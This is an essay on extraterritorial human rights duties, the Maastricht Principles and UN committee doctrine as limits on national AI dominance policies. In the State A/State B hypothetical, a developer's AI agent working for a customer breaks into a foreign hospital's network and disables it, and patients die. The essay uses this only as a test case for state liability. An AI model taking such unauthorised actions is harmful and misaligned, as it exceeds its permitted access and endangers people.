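# Human Rights Law and Duties to People Abroad as Limits on National AI Dominance

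## Human rights duties and the pursuit of national AI dominance

International human rights law sets out what states owe to individual people. It usually covers how a government treats the people who live under it, such as how police treat suspects, censors treat newspapers and health ministries treat patients. Governments also affect people they do not rule, through what they do abroad, what they let their companies do and what they refuse to sell. Lawyers call duties that arise from these effects extraterritorial obligations, and they have argued for decades about how far they go.

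AI dominance means a lead in AI capability large enough to let one state set terms for others, or a policy that aims at such a lead. The United States openly pursues AI dominance, and China aims to lead the world in AI. Whichever state leads, most of the people affected will be noncitizens living outside its territory.

Lawyers disagree about whether human rights law restricts a state's pursuit of AI dominance. Some hold that a state owes duties to everyone it foreseeably affects, while others confine those duties to people under its control. Another view is that the real limit comes from the duty states owe each other to prevent harm across borders. Many governments respond that national security comes first.

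### Where the rules come from

International law has no parliament, and its most definite rules are treaties, which bind the states that ratify (formally accept) them. Two treaties of 1966 matter most here. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) covers life, torture, fair trial, privacy and expression. The UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), or ICESCR, covers work, health, education and the benefits of science. In Europe, the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950 covers much the same rights as the ICCPR, and a court in Strasbourg enforces it.

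Each of the two leading AI powers has ratified only one of the Covenants. The United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992 but has only signed the ICESCR, while China ratified the ICESCR in 2001 but has only signed the ICCPR. An argument based on the right to share in scientific progress, which the ICESCR protects, therefore has treaty backing only against China, and an argument based on the right to life, which the ICCPR protects, has it only against the United States.

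Custom can fill such gaps because it binds states that never signed anything. It requires a consistent practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief that law requires the practice. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), the international lawyer Kurosaki adds that the practice and belief of the states with most at stake carry special weight, so a majority vote does not settle the matter. A rule about AI that the leading AI states rejected would therefore be hard to establish as custom. The number of states that support a rule still matters, and Kurosaki thinks that the common position of the African Union's 55 states on cyber intrusions is helping to move the law toward their view. He also draws on the International Court of Justice's judgment in the *Nicaragua* case to argue that a state weakens a customary rule when it claims a right to act as it did, but not when it breaks the rule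 and denies doing so. The legal reasons governments give for their AI policies therefore matter, as do the policies themselves.

Besides treaties and customary law, a large body of non-binding material addresses states' duties beyond their borders, including declarations, resolutions, and expert statements such as the Maastricht Principles of 2011. A state does not break the law merely by ignoring this material. It carries weight when a court or committee uses it to interpret a treaty, or when states later write it into one.

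Treaty bodies, the committees of independent experts that monitor the UN human rights treaties, are harder to classify. ICCPR article 28 creates the Human Rights Committee, whose eighteen members are nationals of states that have joined the treaty but serve in their personal capacity. The ICESCR, as adopted, created no such committee. It had states report to the UN Economic and Social Council, a body of governments, which set up an expert committee only in 1985. Both committees publish general comments, which are their interpretations of their treaties. General comments are influential and lawyers often cite them, but they are not binding by themselves. Much of the authority for duties to people abroad consists of general comments, which governments can openly disagree with and not follow.

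### What a duty asks of a state

Lawyers divide a state's human rights duties into three kinds. A state respects a right by not violating it, protects it by stopping others from violating it, and fulfils it by helping to bring it about. Under the right to health, for example, a government that hacks a hospital fails to respect the right, one that lets a chemical works poison a town's wells fails to protect it, and one that could afford clinics but builds none may fail to fulfil it. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so how far human rights law limits the pursuit of AI dominance depends heavily on the duty to protect, and on whether that duty extends to people those companies harm in other countries.

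Human rights duties also divide into duties of result and duties of conduct. A duty of result obliges a state to bring about an outcome. The ban on torture in ICCPR article 7 is a duty of result where a state's own officials are concerned. If an officer tortures a prisoner, the state has broken the law, however well it trained him. A duty of conduct obliges a state to make a proper effort. The central duty in the ICESCR is mostly of this type, since each state undertakes to "take steps", to the maximum of its available resources, towards achieving rights progressively. The same treaty also contains duties of result. Under article 14, a state that lacks free and compulsory primary schooling must adopt a detailed plan for it within two years, though it may introduce the schooling itself over a reasonable number of years.

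Courts and committees generally treat the duty to protect as a duty of conduct and judge it by due diligence, or reasonable care. They ask what the state knew, what it could have done and what it did. If a company's AI system shuts down a hospital, the shutdown alone does not prove that the government broke a duty to protect the patients. There must also be evidence that the government did not take reasonable care in supervising the company.

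Under ICCPR article 4, a state may also derogate from (formally and temporarily suspend) certain rights when an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation. It must tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why. It may never suspend the right to life or the ban on torture.

### Whom the treaties protect

Most human rights treaties bind a state only towards people within its jurisdiction. Jurisdiction here is distinct from a state's power to make and apply law, which has the same name. A government can regulate a company whose product reaches a billion foreigners without having human rights jurisdiction over any of them. Outside a state's own territory, the usual test for human rights jurisdiction is effective control, meaning actual power over a place, as an occupying army has, or over a person, as a jailer has.

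The treaties fix the circle of people they protect in different words.

| Provision | What the state undertakes | Towards whom |
|---|---|---|
| ICCPR, article 2(1) | "to respect and to ensure" the rights | "all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction" |
| ECHR, article 1 | to "secure" the rights | "everyone within their jurisdiction" |
| ICESCR, article 2(1) | "to take steps, individually and through international assistance and co-operation" | no clause; later articles speak of "the right of everyone" |

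Article 2(1) of the ICCPR covers individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". If "and" has its ordinary meaning, a person must meet both conditions, and the treaty protects nobody abroad. The United States has long read it that way, but the Human Rights Committee reads the phrase as covering people who meet either condition. Other parts of the Covenant are hard to reconcile with the strict reading. Article 12(4), for example, protects the right to enter one's own country, and a person whom a government has locked out is usually abroad. A third reading applies the territorial limit only to the duty to "ensure" rights. The duty to respect rights would then apply everywhere, and only the more demanding duty to ensure them would stop at the border. Only this last reading comes close to covering a patient in a foreign hospital whom no official of the state has ever met,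 and only where the state itself caused the harm.

Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not mention territory, so whether a state owes duties under the Convention to people abroad depends on how the Strasbourg court interprets "jurisdiction". The Convention does not bind the United States or China, but it matters because the court has decided many of the hardest cases on people outside a state's borders, and because the Convention binds European governments that have their own AI ambitions.

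The ICESCR is the most open of the three, so advocates of wide duties rely on it. Its article 2(1) mentions international assistance and cooperation, "especially economic and technical", but neither territory nor jurisdiction. By contrast, the schooling duty in article 14 covers a state's "metropolitan territory or other territories under its jurisdiction". The drafters may therefore have left a territorial limit out of article 2(1) on purpose, but they may also have taken it for granted, since governments provide schools, clinics and pensions at home.

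The treaty's wording on cooperation is also weaker than it first appears. Under article 23, international action includes concluding conventions, adopting recommendations, providing technical assistance and holding meetings. Article 11, on the standard of living, refers to cooperation "based on free consent". In article 15, on science, states "recognize the benefits" of international contacts, whereas elsewhere they "undertake" to act. Refusing to cooperate in any of these ways would be hard to reconcile with the treaty, but it is much less clear that the treaty obliges any particular state to hand over any particular technology.

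Article 1, which is the same in both Covenants, has no jurisdiction clause. It gives "all peoples" the right of self-determination, by which they freely determine their political status and pursue their own development. States must promote and respect that right in conformity with the UN Charter. The right belongs to peoples, though, so a single patient or voter cannot easily invoke it.

### Dominance as national policy

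The US government itself uses the word "dominance" to describe its goal in AI. The executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It presents this as a way to make the country more competitive and more secure, and to help people flourish. The order gave officials 180 days to write a plan.

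The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It opens with a quotation from the president calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. According to the plan's introduction, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and reap economic and military benefits. The plan therefore calls for the United States to export its full range of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, and to deny adversaries advanced computing power. It also calls for allies to adopt US export controls and not to "backfill", that is, sell what American firms are barred from selling. If they do, the plan recommends putting pressure on them, including through secondary tariffs.

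The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an executive order of the same month, explicitly links exports to dominance. It calls for other countries to adopt American technologies, standards and governance models in order to strengthen alliances and secure continued dominance. This is close to setting terms for others. The White House's stated motive is partly defensive, since the Action Plan presents American exports as a way to stop rivals from making US allies dependent on their technology. The plan also supports open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A country that runs such a model on its own machines depends much less on the state it came from.

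Trump restated the dominance policy in a further order published in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He described a race with adversaries "for supremacy" and said the policy would now be pursued through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order of June 2026, attributes the American lead to talent and to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. That month's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives as an aim that the country "continues to dominate globally". In September 2026 the president told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc's *Trump orders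 US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, so the older and newer documents concern the same technology.

China's government has stated an aim to lead in AI, which is at least compatible with an aim to dominate. The State Council's 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. But China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asserts the equal right of all countries to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. As a target of export controls, China has obvious reasons to take these positions, but that does not make them wrong.

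China's conduct fits the language less well. The political philosopher Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, argues that China exports surveillance systems together with "governance templates" that let governments monitor their populations closely while granting them few rights. He also criticizes the United States for combining great technological power with weak governance. He argues that countries outside the big blocs must decide how to relate to each bloc, and that every choice has drawbacks. Many are trying to keep some independence. Kurosaki cites an index that, by January 2026, had counted nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries to build AI capabilities free of foreign control.

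### Four kinds of state conduct

A policy of national AI dominance covers at least four kinds of conduct, which are subject to different human rights duties. The policy is therefore too broad to call lawful or unlawful as a whole.

A state may build or fund AI capability. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes one such programme, in which the Department of Energy combines national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data into a single AI platform for research. This does not directly affect foreigners' rights, and the ICESCR includes the development of science among the steps that states should take. A legal objection would have to rest on the capability's purpose or foreseeable consequences.

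A state may also use AI abroad in war, espionage or cyber operations. The duty to respect is relevant here, and the causal chain is short because the state's own agents carry out the act. Yet an operator who breaks into a foreign network from their own country controls neither the territory nor the people at the other end, so the jurisdiction clauses still cause difficulty. States have also avoided committing themselves to limits under other rules. According to Kurosaki, the United States has avoided saying whether an intrusion into foreign networks can breach sovereignty as such, and the United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule exists yet. Both positions leave the states' own intelligence agencies more room to carry out such intrusions.

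Withholding technology is harder to classify. The White House proposes to deny adversaries advanced computing power, extend controls to more of the chip-making process and get allies to adopt similar controls. If a state has never supplied a technology, the complaint must be that it failed to fulfil a right, and duties to fulfil are the weakest across borders. If it cuts off technology that people already rely on, or stops a third country from supplying it, the conduct looks more like interference, and a lawyer would argue that it falls under the duty to respect.

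Finally, a state may leave its companies unregulated. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Trump administration rescinded the order and removed the reporting requirements, as Risse recounts. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation in September 2026. The lack of regulation is a matter of degree, however. Risse lists health, credit, children's privacy and civil rights laws that constrain particular uses of AI in the United States, and the Action Plan has government experts evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

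The duty at issue is the duty to protect, and the alleged wrong is usually an omission. But it can also be an act, such as removing safeguards that others have put in place. An order published in the Federal Register in December 2025, for example, sets up a task force solely to challenge US states' AI laws and makes some federal funding depend on a state not having "onerous" ones.

### State A and State B

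A hypothetical case helps to keep these questions separate. State A backs a leading AI developer with land, cheap electricity and large government contracts, and has repealed the rule that made the company report its safety tests. State B has no such developer and makes no advanced chips. Both states have ratified both Covenants, so the answer does not depend on whether either is a party. A has no troops, prisons or police in B, and nobody there is under A's effective control in the usual sense. People in B still suffer in three ways.

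One is direct harm. The developer runs an AI agent, a system that carries out long computer tasks with little supervision, on servers in A. In the middle of a job for a private customer, the agent breaks into the network of a hospital in B and disables its systems. Surgeons cancel operations and some patients die. No official in A ordered this or knew of it. The patients' rights to life and to health are at stake, under ICCPR article 6 and ICESCR article 12. A had power over the company and none over the patients. Did it owe the patients anything, and if so, how much care should it have taken over the company? (Had A's own intelligence service been running the agent, the question would be about the duty to respect, and it would look rather different.)

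A state can deny people abroad a technology without intruding on them. Suppose state A bars the export of advanced chips and medical AI models to state B. Hospitals in B have too few radiologists and had counted on one of those models to read scans, and they have no good substitute. A may have a serious reason for the ban, since the same chips have military uses. ICESCR articles 12 and 15 recognise everyone's right to health and to the benefits of scientific progress, and B's own government is primarily responsible for securing those rights for its people. Do the people of B also have a claim against A? Does it matter whether A switched off a model the hospitals were already using or never let them have it?

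With subordination, B receives the technology and it works. B's electricity grid, payment system and hospitals all come to depend on A's models, and no other supplier could replace them quickly. A then agrees to continue service only if B adopts A's technical standards, applies A's export controls to its own neighbours and drops a planned law on AI liability. B's government accepts, because refusal would stop essential services within days. Nobody is hurt and no goods run short, but B has lost some of its freedom to decide its own policies. The nearest right is the self-determination of peoples in article 1 of both Covenants. Does such a bargain violate that right, or is it the ordinary pressure that strong states put on weak ones? If it is a violation, does it begin when A makes its demands, or earlier, when A gains the power to make them?

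## The Maastricht Principles: duties to people a state foreseeably affects

On the broadest view, a state has human rights duties to anyone whose rights it can foresee affecting, wherever that person lives. The patients in State B's hospital would only have to show that State A's conduct foreseeably put their health at risk, not that A controlled them or their country. The fullest statement of this view is the International Commission of Jurists' *Maastricht Principles on Extraterritorial Obligations of States* (2012), a list of 44 principles on economic, social and cultural rights.

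### Who wrote the Principles, and on what authority

Forty experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on 28 September 2011, at a meeting called by Maastricht University and the International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organisation of lawyers. The signatories included academics, staff of campaigning groups such as Amnesty International, several UN special rapporteurs (independent experts who report to the UN on particular rights) and four sitting members of the committees that monitor the two Covenants. All of them signed as individuals, not on behalf of any government.

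The drafters wanted to close a gap between what states can do to people abroad and what they must account for. Economic globalisation had widened that gap, according to the article *Human rights norms for a globalized world*. Scholars had been challenging the territorial reading of human rights law since about 2000, as Gibney, Erdem Türkelli and colleagues recount in *The Routledge Handbook on Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations* (2022). A consortium that formed around this work in 2007 focused at first on economic and social rights, which helps explain the scope of the Principles.

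The signatories describe the text as a clarification of existing law, based on more than a decade of legal research. They start from promises that states have already made. In articles 55 and 56 of the UN Charter, members pledge to act jointly and separately to promote universal respect for human rights, and the pledge has no territorial limit. Article 28 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) entitles everyone to an international order in which their rights can be fully realised. The ICESCR requires international cooperation, and customary law forbids a state to let others use its territory to damage another state. The signatories argue that states that have accepted all of this already owe duties to people abroad, but that there was no clear account of when those duties arise and what they require.

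*Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on Extraterritorial Obligations of States* (De Schutter, Eide and colleagues, 2012) sets out the legal authority for each Principle. All six authors belonged to the drafting group and had an interest in making the support look solid, yet they acknowledge that states still disagree about whether the ICESCR's duty of cooperation is legally binding. The states that negotiated the Covenant argued over whether anyone could claim assistance as a right and never put the question to a vote. Decades later, some industrialised countries would accept only a moral responsibility. De Schutter and colleagues also reject the idea that each state must secure the human rights of every person in the world, and they limit a state's duties abroad to the circumstances that the Principles describe.

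### When a duty arises

Principle 8 defines extraterritorial obligations in two parts. The first covers a state's acts and omissions, at home or abroad, that affect people's rights outside its territory. The second covers "obligations of a global character", which are duties to act, alone and with other states, to realise human rights everywhere. De Schutter and colleagues give the example of a bank lending to projects abroad that lead to forced evictions. The bank's home state must stop such loans on both grounds, because it has power over the bank and shares the global duty. A state with no particular link to a rights problem in another country can owe only the global duty.

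A 2013 article in the *Journal européen des droits de l'homme* calls this double definition a workable compromise whose terminology may mislead, because global obligations call into question whether jurisdiction and causation matter at all. The difference is important for AI because a complaint that A caused harm in B concerns the effects of A's conduct, while a complaint that A ought to share its technology depends mostly on global obligations, where the law is weaker.

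Under Principle 9, a state has duties in any of three situations. The first is when it exercises authority or effective control. The second is when its acts or omissions have foreseeable effects on economic, social and cultural rights, inside or outside its territory. The third is when it is in a position to exercise "decisive influence", or to take measures to realise those rights abroad, in accordance with international law.

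Courts and committees broadly agree that a state has human rights duties wherever it exercises effective control. De Schutter and colleagues can cite the International Court of Justice, which applied human rights treaties to Israel in the occupied Palestinian territory in 2004 and to Uganda in Congo in 2005, as well as the Human Rights Committee and the European Court of Human Rights. But effective control is the only ground that does not protect the people of B.

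The Maastricht position differs from others in treating foreseeable effects as enough to create duties, and this idea has much less support. De Schutter and colleagues cite a European Court judgment that a state can be responsible for acts with "sufficiently proximate repercussions" on rights abroad. They also cite the Human Rights Committee's 2009 decision in *Munaf v. Romania* that a state may be responsible if it is a link in the causal chain that makes a violation elsewhere possible. However, the Committee required the risk of a violation to be a "necessary and foreseeable consequence", judged by what the state knew at the time, which is more demanding than foreseeability alone. The European Court treats duties arising from effects abroad as an exception to the rule that a state's duties apply within its territory. Critics such as the legal philosopher Samantha Besson object that an effect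 alone does not create the relation of authority on which human rights duties depend.

De Schutter and colleagues themselves read Principle 9 narrowly, with two limits that do not appear in its wording. They say that it applies only if the state's authorities knew or should have known that its conduct would have "substantial" effects on rights abroad, and that a state need not answer for remote consequences.

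The third ground, decisive influence, would easily cover a state whose models run another country's electricity grid. But De Schutter and colleagues connect this ground mainly with international assistance, so it depends on the same disputed duty to cooperate.

### Risk, assessment and interference

Under Principle 13, the central prohibition, a state may not act, or fail to act, in a way that creates a real risk of "nullifying or impairing" economic, social and cultural rights abroad. The state is responsible if that result was foreseeable, and uncertainty about the potential impact does not justify its conduct.

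De Schutter and colleagues explain that a "real" risk is one that exists in the world people live in, rather than a theoretical risk that science can never exclude. The word refers to the likelihood of the harm and sets no minimum severity. A state is responsible if its authorities knew or should have known of the risk, so it cannot avoid responsibility by declining to investigate. It is still responsible if another cause also contributed to the harm. The standard is less severe than strict liability because a state is not responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

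Most of the authority for Principle 13 comes from disputes between states, many of them about the environment. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In 1996 the Court recognised a duty to ensure that activities under a state's control respect the environment of other states. The support for precaution is more tentative. In its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, on factories beside a river between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court accepted only that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting the treaty on that river. In 2011 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but did not find that it already was. Principle 13 extends these rulings by analogy, from damage to states and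 their environment to the rights of individual people.

The Maastricht Principles also omit a limit that their sources contain. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that codifies international law, has drafted rules on cross-border harm that cover only "significant" harm. In *Cross-border pollution*, a chapter in the same handbook, Berkes (2022) accepts the Principles as a good basis but criticises their lack of precise thresholds. He argues that state practice requires a minimum level of seriousness and prefers the Human Rights Committee's wording, "direct and reasonably foreseeable".

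Principle 13 doesn't say how serious the harm must be, which is a major weakness when the technology is AI. Suppose a cheap translation model from state A is almost certain to put some translators in state B out of work. The right to work is an economic right, and the effect is likely and foreseeable. Read literally, Principle 13 would oblige A to prevent the export, and the same reasoning would rule out most successful exports of any kind. A court would have to add a threshold of seriousness to make the rule usable.

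Principle 14 requires a state to assess in advance the risks that its "laws, policies and practices" pose to rights abroad. The public must be able to take part, and the state must publish the results and use them to decide on preventive measures and remedies. In *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice found that general international law may now require an environmental assessment where a planned industrial activity could do significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. That is strong authority for assessing a data centre that would draw cooling water from a border river, but much weaker authority for assessing how a national AI strategy would affect health and work abroad. For human rights assessments, De Schutter and colleagues point to tools that a Danish institute and a business forum had developed, and to guidelines on trade agreements that De Schutter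 had written as a UN special rapporteur.

Principles 20 and 21 forbid a state to interfere with rights abroad, either directly or indirectly through another state or an international organisation. Under Principle 21(b), a state must not assist, direct or coerce another state into breaching its duties if it knows the circumstances. This rule has solid support because it closely follows the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. Principle 21(a) goes further and forbids any conduct that impairs another state's ability to comply with its duties, a general ban that the Commission's articles on assistance, direction and coercion do not contain.

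### Companies

A state may be responsible for what a company does, or for failing to regulate it. Under Principles 11 and 12, which also follow the Commission's articles, a company's act counts as the state's own if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if it is exercising governmental authority that the state gave it. Supporting the company is not enough to make the state responsible for its acts. De Schutter and colleagues conclude from the *Nicaragua* judgment that the state must have controlled the company's conduct in the specific instance, however close the two are. The developer's break-in at the hospital is therefore not an act of A merely because A provided the developer with land, electricity and contracts.

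A may still have failed to regulate the developer. Principle 24 requires states to take the measures needed, including legislation, investigation and access to courts, to stop companies they are "in a position to regulate" from impairing economic, social and cultural rights. Under Principle 25, a state has this duty if, for example, the harm originates on its territory, or the company is registered, has its centre of activity or does substantial business there. Where a state can influence a company but not regulate it, Principle 26 provides that it "should" use that influence, for example through public procurement. This wording is weaker than the "must" in Principles 24 and 25.

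De Schutter and colleagues show convincingly that international law usually permits a state to regulate what its companies do abroad. Their evidence that it requires a state to do so comes mainly from UN committees. In 2007, for example, the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination called on Canada to prevent companies registered there from harming indigenous peoples in other countries. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which date from the same year as the Maastricht Principles, contradict the claim that states have this duty. Berkes points out that, according to the Guiding Principles, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate their companies' activities abroad, though it does not generally prohibit it either.

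State A's position differs in one respect, because the agent that attacked the hospital ran on servers inside A. Berkes identifies two ways the Maastricht Principles extend the older rule that a state must not let its territory become a source of harm. The Principles protect individuals as well as states, and they cover company activities partly or wholly abroad. A claim by the patients needs only the extension to individuals. The legal authority for a duty to regulate is therefore stronger when a model runs at home and does damage abroad than when a company's foreign subsidiary does the damage there.

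States may also not be "in a position to regulate" digital technology at all. In their introduction to the handbook, Gibney and colleagues describe individual states, and even the international community, as unable to regulate it in any meaningful way. If that were true of advanced AI, Principle 24 would require very little of states. But A hosts the servers and is one of the developer's largest customers, so it is better placed to regulate the company than almost any other state.

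### Duties that grow with capacity

Principle 29 requires states to take deliberate steps, separately and together, to create an international environment in which everyone can enjoy economic, social and cultural rights. It covers fields including trade, investment and environmental protection, and De Schutter and colleagues add that security agreements may also have to take these rights into account. Under Principle 31, how much a state must contribute depends on its economic, technical and technological capacities, its resources and its influence in international decision-making. De Schutter and colleagues give control over technologies and ownership of intellectual property as examples of technological capacity.

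Under Principle 31, a state that achieved AI dominance would have a greater duty to contribute to the rights of people elsewhere, because a technological lead and influence over global standards both count as capacities. The White House, by contrast, presents the American lead as something to preserve and to deny to adversaries.

The legal support is weakest here. Principle 29 draws on the Universal Declaration, the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development and the Millennium Declaration of 2000, none of which is a treaty. De Schutter and colleagues reply that such declarations show how states understand the treaties they have ratified, but they admit that no rule determines which state must help whom. Since 1970, governments have repeated a target of 0.7 per cent of national income for development aid, but nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for computing power or access to models.

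Berkes is more favourable, finding that the duties to fulfil rights abroad reflect existing state practice. But he is writing about pollution, where customary law already obliges states to cooperate, and it is doubtful that the finding applies to AI.

### What State A would have to do

Suppose A accepted the Principles in full. They would reach the three effects on people in B to different degrees.

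| Principle | What A would have to do | Effects reached |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Assess its AI policies in advance and publish the results | Direct harm, denial and subordination |
| 13 and 20 | Stop conduct that creates a real risk to rights in B, or that impairs them | Direct harm, and denial if A cuts off a service already in use |
| 24 and 25 | Regulate the developer | Direct harm |
| 26 | Use its purchasing power to influence the developer | Direct harm |
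| 21 | Avoid coercing B, or impairing B's ability to meet its own duties | Subordination, once A uses its power |
| 29 and 31 | Help to create conditions for rights abroad, according to its capacity | Denial, and subordination where A shapes international rules |

A's duties would have begun with an assessment, well before any hospital lost its network. Principle 14 covers at least A's decisions to support the developer, repeal the rule on reporting safety tests and ban exports to B. A would have had to assess how each decision could affect health, work and other rights in B. People there, or their representatives, should have had a chance to comment. Testing the developer's models would not have been enough, because the duty concerns the government's own policies. A would then have had to publish its findings. The Principles contain no special exception for national security. Under Principle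 42, a state may limit rights only where international law permits it and with the proper safeguards.

If the assessment showed a real risk that agents would break into hospital systems, A could not repeal the reporting rule and do nothing else. It might keep the rule or replace it with limits on what agents can reach over the internet. It could also write those limits into its contracts with the developer. After the attack, Principle 37 would require A to provide the victims with a remedy, which could mean letting the patients and their families sue in its courts. A could still back the developer and have the most capable AI in the world, because the duties concern the risk to people.

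Denial of access is harder to bring under the Principles. If B's hospitals had never had the medical model, B would have to rely on the duties to fulfil. It could ask A for the model, and A would have to consider the request in good faith under Principle 35. Under Principle 32, states must give priority to minimum essential levels of rights and the needs of disadvantaged groups, so B would have a stronger claim to a model that reads scans in understaffed hospitals than to chips for building a rival developer. If the hospitals were already using the model and A switched it off, there would be a stronger complaint, of direct interference under Principle 20. Principle 22 deals separately with embargoes. In either case, B's own government would remain responsible for doing all it could for its patients.

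B's dependence on A's models would not by itself put A in breach of Principle 21. De Schutter and colleagues quote the International Law Commission's observation that tribunals have refused to hold a dominant state responsible merely because it had the power to interfere in a dependent one. The dominant state must have used that power. The Commission also defines coercion narrowly, as conduct that leaves the other state no effective choice. A threat to cut off electricity, payments and hospitals within days might meet that definition.

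Even then, A must have forced B to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A's demand that B drop its planned law on AI liability comes closest to meeting this test, if the law was meant to protect B's own patients. The last sentence of Principle 24 is also relevant because it prohibits other states from impairing a government's efforts to regulate companies. A demand that B adopt A's technical standards would be much harder to challenge, unless those standards themselves put rights at risk.

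### Which rights, and whose

The deaths among the patients also involve the right to life, which the ICCPR protects. The Maastricht Principles concentrate on economic, social and cultural rights, so they most directly support a complaint about health. But Principle 5 does not exclude civil and political rights, and De Schutter and colleagues regard the legal bases for duties abroad as broadly similar for both groups of rights. The one important difference they recognise is that the ICCPR does not mention international cooperation.

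Kanalan (2018), in *Extraterritorial State Obligations Beyond the Concept of Jurisdiction*, argues that separate rules for the two Covenants produce odd results. Both protect freedom of association. On the usual reading, a state owes that right to people abroad under the ICCPR only if it has jurisdiction over them, but owes it under the ICESCR regardless. Kanalan finds this hard to justify, since both provisions protect the same interest. This is a good argument for consistency, but a government could equally achieve that by applying the jurisdiction test to both treaties.

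The Maastricht Principles draw mainly on the ICESCR, which does not bind the United States because it has not ratified the Covenant. Any duties the Principles identify for the United States must therefore rest on the UN Charter and customary law. The Charter pledge is binding, but it is so general that it is difficult to derive from it a precise duty to publish an impact assessment or regulate a software company.

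In February 2023 another group of experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which concern duties to people who do not yet exist. Like the 2011 text, they are not a treaty. They are relevant to AI dominance because a lead might last for decades. People born in B long after its government accepted A's terms would live with the results but could have had no part in any assessment made beforehand.

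### Existing law or a proposal

The Principles do not bind any state, and their influence depends on who uses them. Maastricht University's *Human Rights Beyond Borders* (2016) reported on their fifth anniversary that civil society groups were increasingly relying on them to hold states to account. In 2015, Victoria Tauli-Corpuz, the UN special rapporteur on the rights of indigenous peoples, recommended them to governments meeting to discuss a treaty on transnational corporations. Gibney and colleagues write that people in the UN and other international forums now commonly refer to them, and that there is some evidence that states increasingly recognize them.

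This shows influence, but it is weaker evidence of law. Some of the UN experts and committee members who developed the same ideas had also signed the Principles, so their work is not fully independent support. A decade after the Principles were published, Gibney and colleagues acknowledged that a systematic survey of state practice remained to be done. Without one, it is hard to claim that customary law supports the whole text.

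The most precise criticism comes from Berkes, who finds that the drafters set a higher standard for the duty to protect people from third parties than state practice supports. He classes this part as "progressive development", meaning a proposal for where the law should go. He lists Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United States as opposing a duty to regulate their companies' conduct abroad. China, Cuba, India, Kenya, Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported one in a 2002 paper at the World Trade Organization. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were therefore on opposite sides. China was then writing mainly as a host to foreign companies, and it might be less enthusiastic now that its own technology companies operate around the world.

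Defenders reply that the law has changed. *Extraterritorial obligations and the obligation to protect* argues that duties abroad, which lawyers once saw as exceptional, are now common practice, citing European Court judgments and the work of UN human rights bodies. Kanalan finds wide acceptance that the ICESCR creates duties beyond a state's jurisdiction, although he concedes that their theoretical foundation is unclear. Since 2011, the UN committees, in general comments 24 and 36, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have moved towards the Maastricht position. But this reply relies on the practice of courts and committees, while customary law depends on the practice and beliefs of states.

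As a compromise, Berkes would apply the duty to regulate companies' conduct abroad first to rights that protect physical integrity and to peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart. This narrower duty would cover the patients who died in B but not the translators who lost their jobs. It might still cover subordination, because Berkes counts peoples' right to self-determination as a peremptory norm, but B would first have to prove that A's terms had violated that right.

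## UN committees and the Inter-American Court: control over the source of harm

The Maastricht Principles are the work of experts who signed as individuals. Between 2015 and 2021, several bodies with an official mandate to interpret human rights treaties reached similar results through different reasoning. They kept the rule that a state owes duties only to people within its jurisdiction, but changed what the state must control for someone to fall within it. On their reading, control over the activity that causes an injury can be enough, even if the state has no control over the injured person or the place where that person lives. State A could owe duties to the patients in B's hospital because it has control over the developer.

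### Companies and pollution

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the ICESCR, applied this idea to companies in its general comment 24 of 2017. Because the treaty contains no territorial limit, the Committee reads it as giving a state duties abroad when the state can influence events there by controlling companies domiciled on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction. The state must take reasonable measures to stop those companies from violating rights in other countries and to provide redress, especially where victims have no effective remedy at home. It breaches this duty if reasonable measures could have prevented a reasonably foreseeable violation, even if officials failed to foresee it or other causes contributed.

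This is close to the Maastricht position, and De Schutter was a member of the Committee when it adopted the comment. General comment 24 covers every right in the ICESCR, including health and work, so it has the widest subject matter of these texts. But it is not binding, and the ICESCR does not bind the United States. The Committee also did not apply the test to any actual company or injury, because it was not deciding a complaint.

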